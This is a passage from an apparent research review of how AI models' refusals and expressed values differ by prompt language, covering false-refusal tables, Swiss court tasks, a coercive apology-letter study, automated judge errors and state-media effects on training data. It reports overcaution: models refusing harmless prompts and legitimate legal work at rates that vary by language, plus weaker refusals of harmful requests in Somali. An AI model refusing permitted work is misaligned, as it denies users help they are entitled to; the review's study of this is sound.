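Neuwinger and colleagues measured how often three open models, which anyone can download and run, refused harmless prompts. The table shows each model's rate of these false refusals in six of the languages.

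| Prompt language | Apertus | Olmo | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 14.6% | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Arabic | 7.5% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| Chinese | 8.6% | 10.2% | 5.9% |
| Amharic | 14.3% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| Bosnian | 12.4% | 44.6% | 17.8% |
| Croatian | 13.2% | 45.6% | 17.8% |

If strict societies produced strict models, Arabic should get more refusals than Dutch in every column. Apertus refused about twice as often in Dutch. Amharic got the most refusals of the six from Llama and the fewest from Olmo. Bosnian and Croatian, which are nearly the same language but whose speakers mostly belong to different religions, got nearly the same rate from each model. That is what one would expect if the refusals depended on the words of a prompt more than on the morals of the people who use them, though it is only one pair. Additional safety training in many languages brought Apertus down to zero in all six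 languages and Llama to 1.2% or less. (The researchers give no such figures for Olmo.)

Telling a model who is asking can change the language in which it refuses most often. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small open models on tasks that a court might give them. One task was to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments in English, French and German. Without any introduction, Llama refused most often in German (25.6% of paragraphs, compared with 18.8% in English and 12.5% in French). When the user first claimed to be legal counsel at a national supreme court, Llama refused most often in English (69.0%, compared with 28.5% in German and 23.4% in French).

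The introduction raised Apertus's refusal rate mainly in French, from 1.1% to 19.3%, compared with a rise from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. The pattern was similar on a separate set of 1,000 harmless questions about topics such as violence and crime. Without the introduction, refusals of these questions were about equally rare in French and German. Adding it multiplied the French refusals by almost 16 and doubled the German ones. The other two models, Gemma and Qwen, refused hardly any of the court paragraphs in any language.

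It is hard to think of a moral norm that would lead French speakers, but not German speakers, to object to helping a supreme court. The result also complicates the case for a context policy, because a stated profession is declared context, and here it made the models less willing to do legitimate work, by amounts that depended on the language.

### Requests for serious harm

*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found that four small, older open models refused requests for help with serious harm far less often in Somali than in English, which left Somali speakers with less protection. The reason for such a gap can hardly be that a language's speakers approve of the harm.

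The gaps were smaller in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a test by government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property and crime, and gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Annotators who knew the language judged an answer acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

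Both models stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results in every language. Those results include attempts to trick the models, where they tended to fall furthest behind English, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary requests. Averaged over all the tasks, results in French differed from those in English by only about one percentage point. The models were as likely to do worse in English as in Cantonese. Both models protected privacy best in a language other than English, beating their English results by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

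However, some answers counted as acceptable without being refusals, such as Telugu answers that were too garbled to help anyone. The two models also differed within a single language, with one refusing 44% of the Mandarin prompts from the largest set and the other refusing 23%. The institutes finished these tests by February 2025, and newer models may do better.

### A request closer to the disputed middle

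There is much less evidence on conduct that some societies condemn and others accept. Multilingual tests mostly use requests for serious harm, or harmless requests that resemble them. Few studies from 2026 measure refusals of morally contested requests in several languages. The one most similar to the letter about moving in also involves a letter and a couple.

In *Same violence, different answer* (2026), Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch wrote a request from a woman whose boyfriend wants to see her phone's location at all times. She refused at first and now wants help with a letter that apologises, takes all the blame and promises to comply. The request names no country. Its eight versions differed in the boyfriend's excuse and his distress. Claude generated the variations from the researchers' English text, which they then edited, and native speakers translated all eight versions into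 eight other languages. Seven models answered each version seven times in each language, which gave 3,528 answers.

Chang and colleagues think a model should refuse to write the letter because the letter would express the boyfriend's control in the woman's own words. Others might reply that an adult can decide for herself what to write to her boyfriend. Even people who share the researchers' worry about control could disagree about whether a refusal would help her.

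GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined every request in every language. The other five models together declined 76% of requests in Hebrew, 70% in English, 61% in Catalan, 55% in Russian, 52% in French, 50% in Arabic, 47% in Spanish, 36% in Hindi and 20% in Chinese. These five models differed widely from one another. DeepSeek declined 84% of the English requests and 2% of the Chinese ones. Mistral, made by a French company, declined 88% in Hebrew, 66% in English and 13% in French.

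One possible explanation is that the text in each language taught the models a narrower or wider idea of partner violence. This has some support, since the models declined 36% of requests in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese combined, compared with 57% in the five European languages. But the rates in French and Arabic were almost the same, and Mistral declined more often in Arabic (25%) than in Spanish (5%). In all nine languages, the five models also declined more often when the boyfriend said he only wanted to keep her safe than when he spoke only of love. They seem to have responded to some of the same warning signs in every language, though their refusal rates differed.

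The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as a refusal. Many of the letters in Spanish, Catalan and French agreed to the tracking but left out the self-blame and called the decision her own free choice. Chang and colleagues count these as failures to decline. Under this report's definition they are partial refusals, since the woman had asked for a letter in which she took the blame. If we add them to the full refusals, the five models refused at least in part 89% of the time in English and about half the time in Hindi and Chinese. That gap is still large, but smaller than the 70% against 20% for full refusals alone.

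This study alone cannot show that refusals follow moral norms, even where the languages rank in the expected order. The people most likely to want the apology refused are those who put a woman's independence first. For the letter about moving in, they are probably those who put marriage and parental authority first. A model that followed its users' norms should therefore refuse the apology more often in English than in Arabic, and the letter about moving in more often in Arabic. A model that simply had more safety training in English might refuse both more often in English. Researchers would need to test both letters on the same models to tell these explanations apart.

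Refusals on political topics, which are also contested, can depend on the country a request concerns, even when the language stays the same. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) built 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half from censored tweets and half from questions that are sensitive in China. They rewrote the questions to fit other countries, including the United States, France, Russia, Italy and Israel. Seven models refused most often when a question concerned China or Russia and least often when it concerned the United States or France.

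The researchers nevertheless conclude that refusals "do not differ across countries". They seem to mean that a model which refuses often for one country tends to refuse often for the others. Refusal rates could still differ overall between China and France, so the results do not support the broader wording. The differences between models were large. Llama 3.1 8B refused most often, fully refusing 63% of the prompts, while the model that refused least often refused about 20%.

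The study did not vary the prompt language, but it matters for studies that do. People who write in Chinese presumably ask about China more often than people who write in French. If a model refuses more questions in Chinese, the topics may be the reason, and it might refuse the same questions just as often in French.

### How models word a refusal

Models can also phrase refusals differently in different languages. The Canadian annotator of the Farsi answers in the joint exercise found that English refusals tended to begin with "I cannot", while Farsi ones began with an explanation and refused later. Often the Farsi answer contained no refusal and addressed a more innocent question instead. The Korean team saw something similar. Vij and colleagues report that refusals in Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean avoid a direct no because speakers would find it impolite.

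If that is right, models are following local norms of manners rather than morals. But the evidence is thin. Only one person judged the Farsi answers, the French team's own example of a good refusal opens with *Je ne peux pas* ("I cannot"), and the Japanese team describes no such pattern. The off-topic answers in Farsi might also come from a weak grasp of the language rather than from politeness.

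Indirectness can be harmful. One prompt in the exercise concerned denying girls an education. The English answer condemned the idea as sexist, whereas the Farsi answer said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only faintly. The annotators accepted both answers, but a reader could easily take the Farsi one as leaving the matter open. A user who gets general advice about talking to parents instead of the letter they asked for may also not realise that the model has refused, and so may not think to ask again or go elsewhere.

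Models can even give more supportive answers in languages where they refuse less often. Chang and colleagues scored whether each answer named the boyfriend's behaviour as control, told the woman she was not to blame and treated the decision as hers. Answers in Catalan, French, Spanish and Russian scored higher on average than answers in English, although the models wrote the letter more often in those four languages. Someone who looked only at refusals would conclude that English speakers got better treatment.

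Some differences have little to do with refusing. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, put 12 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in six European languages. One prompt said that "they" thought it would be better if "we" didn't come, and asked what to do. In German, the model asked for more information before it gave any advice, in all three runs. In French, it went straight on to reflect on the situation. A hurried annotator might mark the German answers as unhelpful, but a request for clarification is not a refusal. (The sample is small, and Baluta was the only assessor.)

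### Can the counts be trusted?

Most studies leave much of the counting to an automated judge, a second model that classifies each answer. The joint exercise compared such a judge with human annotators, and in Japanese the judge missed many refusals. The annotators counted 152 refusals among 400 answers from one model, and the judge found 67 of them. For the other model, it found 150 of 224. A researcher who relied on the judge would have put the first model's refusal rate at 17% instead of 38%.

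The judge's errors vary with the language. In Farsi, it usually detected a refusal only at the start of an answer, so a judge is likely to undercount refusals in languages where models refuse indirectly. In Swahili, it missed an answer that began "Sorry, I can't" but counted more refusals overall than the annotators did. Across all its classifications, the judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and no more than about 5% of the English ones. Errors this large could make refusal rates appear to differ between languages when they don't, or hide a real difference.

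People are not perfectly reliable either. Korean reviewers disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Several languages had only one annotator. The Japanese team notes that annotators could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them agree with it more often.

Translation can change the request itself. One English prompt in the exercise asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy". A model that refused in English and helped in Malay would then be responding reasonably to two different requests. Models also don't always answer in the language of the prompt. One of the two answered Farsi prompts in English 35% of the time, and one answered Telugu prompts in English more than 75% of the time. We can learn little about how politely a model refuses in Telugu from refusals it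 wrote in English.

These problems affect some of the findings above more than others. Zhang and colleagues explain how they classified stereotypes but not how they identified refusals, so they may have missed a few in Swahili, where they counted none. Chang and colleagues had native speakers check 542 answers and found that automated coding overstated full refusals by about two percentage points, far too little to explain a 50-point gap between English and Chinese. Kucherenko and colleagues checked by hand that Apertus's German answers did what the user asked.

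The observed differences can therefore be sorted as follows:

- **Whether a model refuses.** The English and Swahili sentences, the Swiss judgments and the apology letters all belong here. These are the differences that a moral norm could in principle explain, though for the first two such an explanation is far-fetched.
- **How it words the refusal.** The roundabout answers in Farsi and Korean belong here, if the annotators read them correctly. Norms of politeness are a better candidate for these than norms about right and wrong.
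- **Whether the measurement can be trusted.** The 85 Japanese refusals that the judge missed and the Malay prompt about handwriting belong here. They say nothing about anyone's norms, but in a table of refusal rates they would look just like the others.

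## Do a model's expressed values move toward those of the language's speakers?

If a model has absorbed the moral norms of Arabic speakers, its answers in Arabic should be closer to what Arabic speakers believe than its answers in English are. A difference between the two sets of answers is not enough to show this, because a clumsy translation can change an answer, and a model often answers the same question differently when asked again.

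Researchers have mostly asked models for opinions or advice instead of counting refusals. Opinions are only indirect evidence about refusals, but researchers can compare them with surveys, which rarely cover what people think a chatbot should decline.

### How to measure the movement

Suppose a researcher asks a model how justifiable sex before marriage is, on the 1-to-10 scale of the World Values Survey (WVS). The model answers 8 in English and 6 in Indonesian, and every Indonesian speaker answers 2. Switching to Indonesian has moved the model's answer two points closer to the speakers' answer, from six points away to four. If the model had answered 10 in Indonesian, the shift would have been just as large, but away from the speakers.

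Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, use a formula for this:

alignment = *d*(*B*, *H*) − *d*(*R*, *H*)

Here *B* is the model's answer in English, *R* is its answer in the other language, *H* is the distribution of survey answers from speakers of that language, and *d* is a distance between 0 and 1. The size of the shift is *d*(*R*, *B*). Alignment cannot exceed the shift, so dividing alignment by shift gives the net share of the movement that brought the model closer to the speakers. This share is 100% if the model moved directly toward them and −100% if it moved directly away from them.

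The measure works only where speakers lean one way. If half of them answer 1 and half answer 10, every answer the model could give is an average of 4.5 points from the speakers' answers, so no shift counts as movement toward or away from them. If a model's answers vary randomly around its English answer, steps away from the speakers increase this average distance at least as much as steps toward them reduce it, so chance alone should produce an alignment of zero or slightly less.

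### Answers that hardly change

In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2025) looked for large differences and found few. She wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, some copied from it and others phrased as requests for advice, and paid translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp answered each question three times in each of these languages and in English, for a total of 810 answers.

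The answers were liberal nearly everywhere. In all six languages, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's and that men make better leaders. Piper also wrote to ChatGPT as a parent who doesn't "believe in" their son being gay. It gave nearly the same answer in each language, telling the parent to reconsider and not to judge him. Most people in India call homosexuality unacceptable, so a model that followed its users' norms would likely have answered differently in Hindi.

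There were exceptions, but some that looked cultural did not hold across models. When Piper asked in Chinese which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT picked good manners, independence and hard work. In English it picked tolerance, independence and perseverance. The Chinese answer fits a familiar idea of Chinese upbringing, but DeepSeek consistently put tolerance first when asked in Chinese. DeepSeek also tried to talk a user out of attending a protest when the user wrote in Chinese, but not in English. ChatGPT readily gave protest advice in Chinese, so the caution seems to come from DeepSeek rather than from the language.

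Three answers per question are enough to detect a reversal of opinion but often too few to detect a modest shift. Piper's results therefore show that the models did not adopt a different morality in each language, but they do not rule out small shifts.

She suggests that the answers may be uniform because models reason about the question in English and then translate their conclusion. She saw Claude do this in a few conversations in a chat window. If other models do the same, the prompt language affects little more than the final wording. But most of her answers came through a programming interface, so it is uncertain whether this explains them.

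*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested the idea by varying the two languages separately. Nine models judged whether the narrator of a dilemma had acted wrongly. The dilemma was in English or Chinese, and the models were told to reason in one language or the other. On 847 dilemmas from an English-language forum, switching the reasoning language changed the share of narrators that a model condemned by 7.2 percentage points on average, while switching the dilemma's language changed it by 3.5 points. This supports Piper's suggestion, since a model that always reasons in English would not show the larger effect. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when instructed to.

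The direction of the shift fits less well with the idea that models absorb norms. Most models became more lenient when both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese. On a second set of 1,048 dilemmas, from a Chinese source, Chinese annotators had condemned half of the narrators, while the models condemned only about 30%. The 50% figure is at best a rough guide to Chinese opinion, because the researchers derived it from multiple-choice answers. Greater leniency in Chinese therefore took most models further from the Chinese annotators. The models also ranked moral considerations in nearly the same order in both languages.

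### Answers that do change

In a small test from March 2026, an independent researcher asked two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini) and two Anthropic models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6), in Arabic and other languages, to score topics from 0 to 100 on how much they matter to society and how good they are for it. Scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion were generally lower in Arabic than in the other languages, and scores for Islam, Christianity and religion in general were higher. Of the studies described here, this one gives the clearest sign that models move toward the values of a language's speakers on the kind of conduct discussed in the letter about moving in.

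Chinese did not fit this pattern. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese. Most Chinese respondents in the older Pew survey disapproved even of sex between unmarried adults, so the scores probably don't reflect Chinese public opinion. The test covered only four languages and a short list of topics. It also did not compare the scores with a survey, so we don't know how far the Arabic answers moved toward Arabic speakers' views.

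A much larger study, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), sampled 309,815 real conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on three Claude models and on the 20 languages that people use most on Claude.ai. An automated tool running on Claude marked each of 339 values, such as honesty or encouragement, as present or absent in Claude's replies. A statistical procedure then grouped the values that tend to occur together into four axes.

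| Axis | Where Claude leaned furthest |
|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Deference in Arabic, caution in English |
| Warmth or rigour | Warmth in Hindi and Arabic, rigour in English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Candour in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

"Execution" here means giving a polished and confident result instead of dwelling on doubts. Claude's responses differed most between languages in warmth and rigour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite, used more humour, and praised the user's ideas more often. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence.

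The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Adjusting for users' values matters because people who write in Arabic may mention their faith more often, and a model that replied in similar terms would then look more religious in Arabic. But the adjustment can only remove differences that the labels capture, and Claude may apply its labels a little differently in Arabic and English.

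The four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values from one conversation to another. Language accounts for only part of that 15%. The rest comes from the choice of model and everything else that differs between conversations.

None of the axes runs from permissive to strict, so Claude could be warmer in Arabic to someone who is moving in with a partner and still give the same advice as in English. Anthropic also did not compare Claude's values with what speakers of each language believe, so the study can't show whether Claude moved toward them. The researchers say they don't know what causes the differences or how many of them are desirable. Warmth may suit the conversational norms of Hindi, but someone who asks for feedback on a business plan in Hindi may come away with a better opinion of it than someone who asks about the same plan in Russian.

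Language can also affect texts that are supposed to be neutral. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write roughly 74,000 short passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers trained a program to tell the first two groups apart, then used it to place the neutral passages on a line between them.

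The language of the prompt affected the neutral position about five times as much as the choice of model did. Both effects were small next to that of the request's wording, since 88% of the variation was between passages by the same model, in the same language, on the same topic. All the models received the same translated phrases, so some of the language effect may come from the translations. Replacing one phrase with a near-synonym in the same language moved the neutral position by 0.163 units, while changing the language moved it by 0.284.

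### Which way the answers move

Wedgwood and colleagues apply the measure of alignment most directly. They asked four models 101 questions from the WVS in Arabic, English, Spanish, French, Hindi, Russian and Chinese. In one condition, only the language changed. In another, the prompt named a country and asked how someone from there would answer. The percentages in the table are the average alignment divided by the average shift.

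| Model | Shift, language only | Alignment, language only | Net share toward speakers, language only | Net share when predicting a named country's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | −4% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | −10% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 9% | 32% |
| Qwen3 | 0.128 | −0.034 | −27% | 13% |

When only the language changed, the models' answers shifted by more than a tenth of the scale, but almost none of the net movement was toward the values of the language's speakers. Three of the four models ended up slightly further from those values. The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude are about what random variation would produce, but Qwen, a Chinese model, moved away by more than that.

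The last column suggests that ignorance is not the whole explanation. The models knew something about how opinion differs between countries, and all of them moved in the right direction when the task was to predict it. They did best on religion and worst on trust in institutions. When the language was the only clue, they made little use of this knowledge. (Gemini's figures are less certain than the others, because it hedged or refused on about 15% of the questions in the language-only condition.)

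Models have patchy knowledge of how norms differ between societies. When Eriksson and colleagues asked four recent models to estimate how people in 90 societies rate everyday behaviour, the estimated differences between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. Asking in the local language helped a little. When the researchers tried each of four languages with each of four societies, the extra variation matched real differences better in two models but not in the other two. No model reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States.

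Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini, an older model, how justifiable 13 actions from the survey's moral items are, using the languages that survey teams had used in each country. Its answers varied with the language, but on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex they stayed close to the range typical of WEIRD countries. The model therefore made WEIRD and other countries look more alike than they are. One passage in the paper describes its answers for non-WEIRD countries as more restrictive than local opinion, but the paper's discussion implies they were more permissive, since people in WEIRD countries accept these things more.

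The model was liberal on some questions, but it condemned tax evasion and fare-dodging almost totally in every language, more strictly than most of the people surveyed. Its answers on political violence differed more between countries than people's answers do, even though acceptance of political violence is low nearly everywhere.

Amayuelas and colleagues also checked whether their neutral positions followed public opinion. They matched 11 of their topics to questions in the WVS and averaged the answers across countries to get a figure for each language. No topic showed a significant correlation. With only 16 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, even before correcting for running 11 tests, so they could have missed a weaker one. Their measure may also miss some cultural influence. If a model wrote more conservative arguments on both sides in Arabic, its neutral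 passages could become more conservative too and still lie halfway between them.

Studies that compare models with people's moral judgements, rather than their survey answers, are older or use smaller models. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, in 107 languages. The models chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, such as a boy or an elderly man. The study compared their choices with about 40 million made by people in an earlier online experiment. Few models matched human preferences well overall, and the match was about equally good in major and minor languages. This is some evidence against the idea that models simply learn a language's morality from its text, because they have far more text to learn from in the major languages and so should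 match those speakers better.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a fairer standard for each language. One of its four sets of dilemmas has versions in six languages, each with judgements from native speakers. If models took on the norms of each language, they should agree with its speakers about equally well in all six. On a score where 1 is perfect agreement, the 13 open models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

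A model could score low in Hindi either because it understands the language poorly or because it doesn't share Hindi speakers' values. The researchers therefore also tested whether the moral concerns that the native speakers reported in a questionnaire, such as care, authority and purity, predicted the models' choices. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of these concerns did.

The models' explanations were more alike than their verdicts. The model that the researchers examined most closely argued mainly from consequences in five of the six languages and mainly from duty in Hindi. Farid and colleagues note that the Hindi result fits earlier work on South Asian ethics, but Arabic, Chinese and Russian showed no comparable local pattern. For another model, OLMo, they could match the wording of answers to documents in its training data. For its Chinese answers, about 89% of the matching web documents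 were in Chinese. So a model can draw on text in a language without reaching the verdicts of that language's speakers.

Some results suggest that a model's expressed values do move toward those of the language's speakers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared American and Chinese models and found that prompting in the language of a country brought answers to a moral questionnaire closer to those of its people, more readily when the model came from that country. On the World Values Survey (WVS), the effect depended on whether the prompt also told the model to play someone of that nationality.

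Results for open-ended advice are also mixed. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested models on ten personal dilemmas about matters such as arranged marriage and the care of ageing parents. The prompts named the user's country and were written either in English or in a main language of that country. With the country held constant, the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice slightly more favourable to family and community and Gemini 2.5 Flash's slightly more favourable to individual choice, each by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.4's advice. The speakers' values can hardly explain opposite shifts in the same languages. The study was small, and other models scored the advice.

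### Why the studies disagree

The answer format affects how much variation a researcher finds. Piper's agree-or-disagree questions produced less variation than her open ones. A 0-to-100 scale can show shifts that both formats miss. A model whose approval of something falls from 90 to 80 will probably still choose "strongly agree" and may give much the same advice. In the March 2026 test, GPT-5.4's scores typically varied by about six points between languages. The same behavior could therefore look uniform in Piper's experiment and variable in the March test.

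Answers may also depend on how much the question leaves unstated. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports that moral ratings in nine languages diverged when a story only hinted at the institutions involved and converged when it described them explicitly. One explanation is that a model fills gaps with whatever the language makes likely. In the letter about moving in, the user mentions neither a religion nor a country, so a model might imagine different parents in Arabic than in Dutch.

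The age of the models explains less of the variation between languages than one might expect. Piper suspected that earlier researchers had found more variation because weaker models reason in the user's language. But in March 2026, the scores of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which are newer than the models she tested, varied somewhat more between languages than those of the smaller models, though the difference was not statistically significant. Results for GPT-4o-mini or GPT-3 are still weak evidence about current models, which may vary for other reasons.

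Studies also differ in whether they measure a reply's tone or what it recommends. Anthropic found its largest differences in warmth and rigour, while Piper compared the substance of the advice. An Arabic reply can be gentler than an English one and still recommend the same thing.

Wedgwood and colleagues' near-zero figures average sexual morality together with questions about elections, corruption and the economy, which can hide movement on particular topics. If a model moved toward Arabic speakers on premarital sex and away from them on trust in government, the two shifts would partly cancel out. The figures are good evidence that models do not broadly adopt the values of a language's speakers, but weaker evidence about the few topics on which people disagree most, where someone might want refusals to vary.

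A model's values and its refusals can also change independently. In the March test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly the same scores in most languages, but in Hindi it refused in all 20 attempts. Piper's models sometimes refused borderline questions in English and French that they answered in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese, although their opinions were much the same in all five languages. A model could likewise express approval of living together before marriage in both English and Arabic, but decline to write the letter in one of them.

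## Where do the differences between languages come from?

Suppose a model writes the letter about moving in when asked in Dutch but declines when asked in Arabic. It may have absorbed disapproval of cohabitation from Arabic text. Its safety training may have taught it less about Arabic requests than about Dutch ones. Governments may have shaped the Arabic text it learned from. Or the difference may not be real, because a translator chose a misleading word or the model would have answered differently on another try. More than one of these explanations may be true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions.

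### What each explanation predicts

If models learn norms from the text in a language, their answers in that language should be closer to its speakers' views. Refusals should be more common in Arabic for the letter about moving in, but not for requests that Arabic speakers find unobjectionable. Models from different developers should also shift in the same direction, because they learn from much the same web pages.

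If uneven safety training is the cause, refusals should differ between languages even where moral norms don't, as with the neutral sentences that GPT-5.2 sometimes refused in English but never in Swahili. The pattern should also vary between developers, and more safety training in a language should change it. But this explanation doesn't predict whether a language with little safety training gets more refusals or fewer. A model with little safety training in Arabic may miss the signs of a dangerous request, or it may mistake a harmless request for a dangerous one. A single refusal rate can therefore hardly refute the explanation.

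Text shaped by governments is likely to affect a model's answers most on subjects that governments care about, such as their own leaders, and in languages whose speakers mostly live under one government that controls the press. The answers will probably resemble the official position, whether or not the public shares it.

Noise should shrink when researchers average over enough attempts and wordings of the same question. A poor translation is harder to spot because it can give the same result every time. It also affects every model that receives it, so agreement between models does not prove that a difference is real. If a poor translation caused the difference, it should disappear when a second translator's version is used.

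### Governments and the text that models learn from

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced government influence from newspapers to chatbots. They mostly studied China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department gives newspapers scripts to print. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that followed these scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

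They first looked for this material in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web pages. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. About 3.1 million Chinese pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the dataset and about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the search term. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

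The datasets behind commercial models are secret, so the researchers tested these models indirectly. They took 20-word phrases typical of the state's articles, gave five models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models completed the phrase almost exactly. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases this way, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages, so the phrases were probably in their training data.

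The researchers tested how such text affects a model by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All the copies were then trained to answer questions using the same English data. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. After 64,000, it answered that China is a democratic country and not an autocracy, while the copy trained on ordinary web pages still answered that China is an autocracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages with a similar script, such as Japanese.

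This experiment probably exaggerates what happens in commercial training. Text used late in training tends to influence a model more, and here the Chinese text came late. A reviewer for *Nature*, which published the study, also objected that real training data mix government text with neutral and critical writing. Waight and colleagues agree that they showed a plausible mechanism but did not reproduce commercial training. Ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable to the government, though less so than the scripted news. Some of that shift may come from opinions that Chinese writers sincerely hold.

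The researchers next asked commercial models, in both Chinese and English, about political leaders, institutions and systems. They translated each pair of answers into one language so that a judge could not tell which answer came from the Chinese prompt. Nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's answers. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on other questions, where guessing would produce 50%. The researchers then used a model to judge the answers of four models, all from 2024 or earlier.

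| Model | Share of questions about China on which the Chinese prompt got the more favourable answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The gap was wider for each company's larger model. It also appeared with questions that real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party. Answers about the United States and the United Kingdom showed no clear pattern, so the models were not simply more positive about every government in Chinese.

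Finally, the researchers asked whether the same thing happens elsewhere. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one government could plausibly influence much of the text in that language. Indonesia qualified, but no Arab country did, because so many countries share Arabic. For each country, they asked the models roughly 134 questions about its politics, in both English and the national language. The less free a country's press was, the more often the answer in its national language was more favourable than the answer in English. For the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the one in the national language was somewhat more critical.

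This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Their citizens may like their governments more, in which case the models would be reflecting real public opinion. The researchers ruled out some other explanations by showing that the pattern mostly disappeared when they asked about the United States or China instead of the country itself, and that it generally held when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the language of comparison. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the same team, reports the same pattern in a rerun on a newer model, GPT-5.5.

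### Published opinion and private belief

These results matter to the moral question because a language-tracking policy is supposed to follow what speakers of a language believe, but a model learns from what they published, which also depends on what editors accepted and what the authorities allowed. Suppose 40% of a country's adults see nothing wrong with living together before marriage, but the law forbids anyone to say so in print. Almost everything a model learned from the country's text on the subject would be disapproving. If it then declined the letter, its refusal would reflect the censorship law and misrepresent what 40% of adults believe.

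The error can also go in the opposite direction. A government that wants more women in paid work may fill the newspapers with articles supporting this while most of the public still objects. A model trained on those newspapers would look more liberal than the people who read them.

The problem is probably worst in languages with little text from outside state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, finds that state media supply up to 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur. Uyghur speakers who want a model to respect their values would have good reason to ask whether it had learned values from state media instead.

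Models that search the web before answering can draw on state media even if they weren't trained on it. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that state-controlled outlets received 16.7% of AI systems' citations to a country's own news outlets when the question was in that country's language, and 6.0% when it was in English. This shows that the language of a question affects which sources a model consults, although a citation does not show that the answer took the outlet's side.

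None of this research tested moral questions. Waight and colleagues asked about presidents and parliaments, and a government that scripts its political news may not control advice columns about marriage. But they suspect that any institution could have a similar influence if it publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language that has little other text and few speakers abroad. They mention religious denominations as a possible example. If a religious authority repeats the same guidance on marriage across thousands of pages, that guidance may affect a model's training more than the doubts of believers who never write about them.

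### Safety training and the questions it targets

If safety training causes refusals, models should refuse most on the topics that developers have marked as risky, even when a user only wants a number on a survey scale. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested this for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Arabic is the main language in all of them except Iran and Turkey. The researchers gave 26 models 864 questions from the WVS and a similar survey, the Arab Opinion Index. Together, the two surveys contain 1.53 million human answers to these questions.

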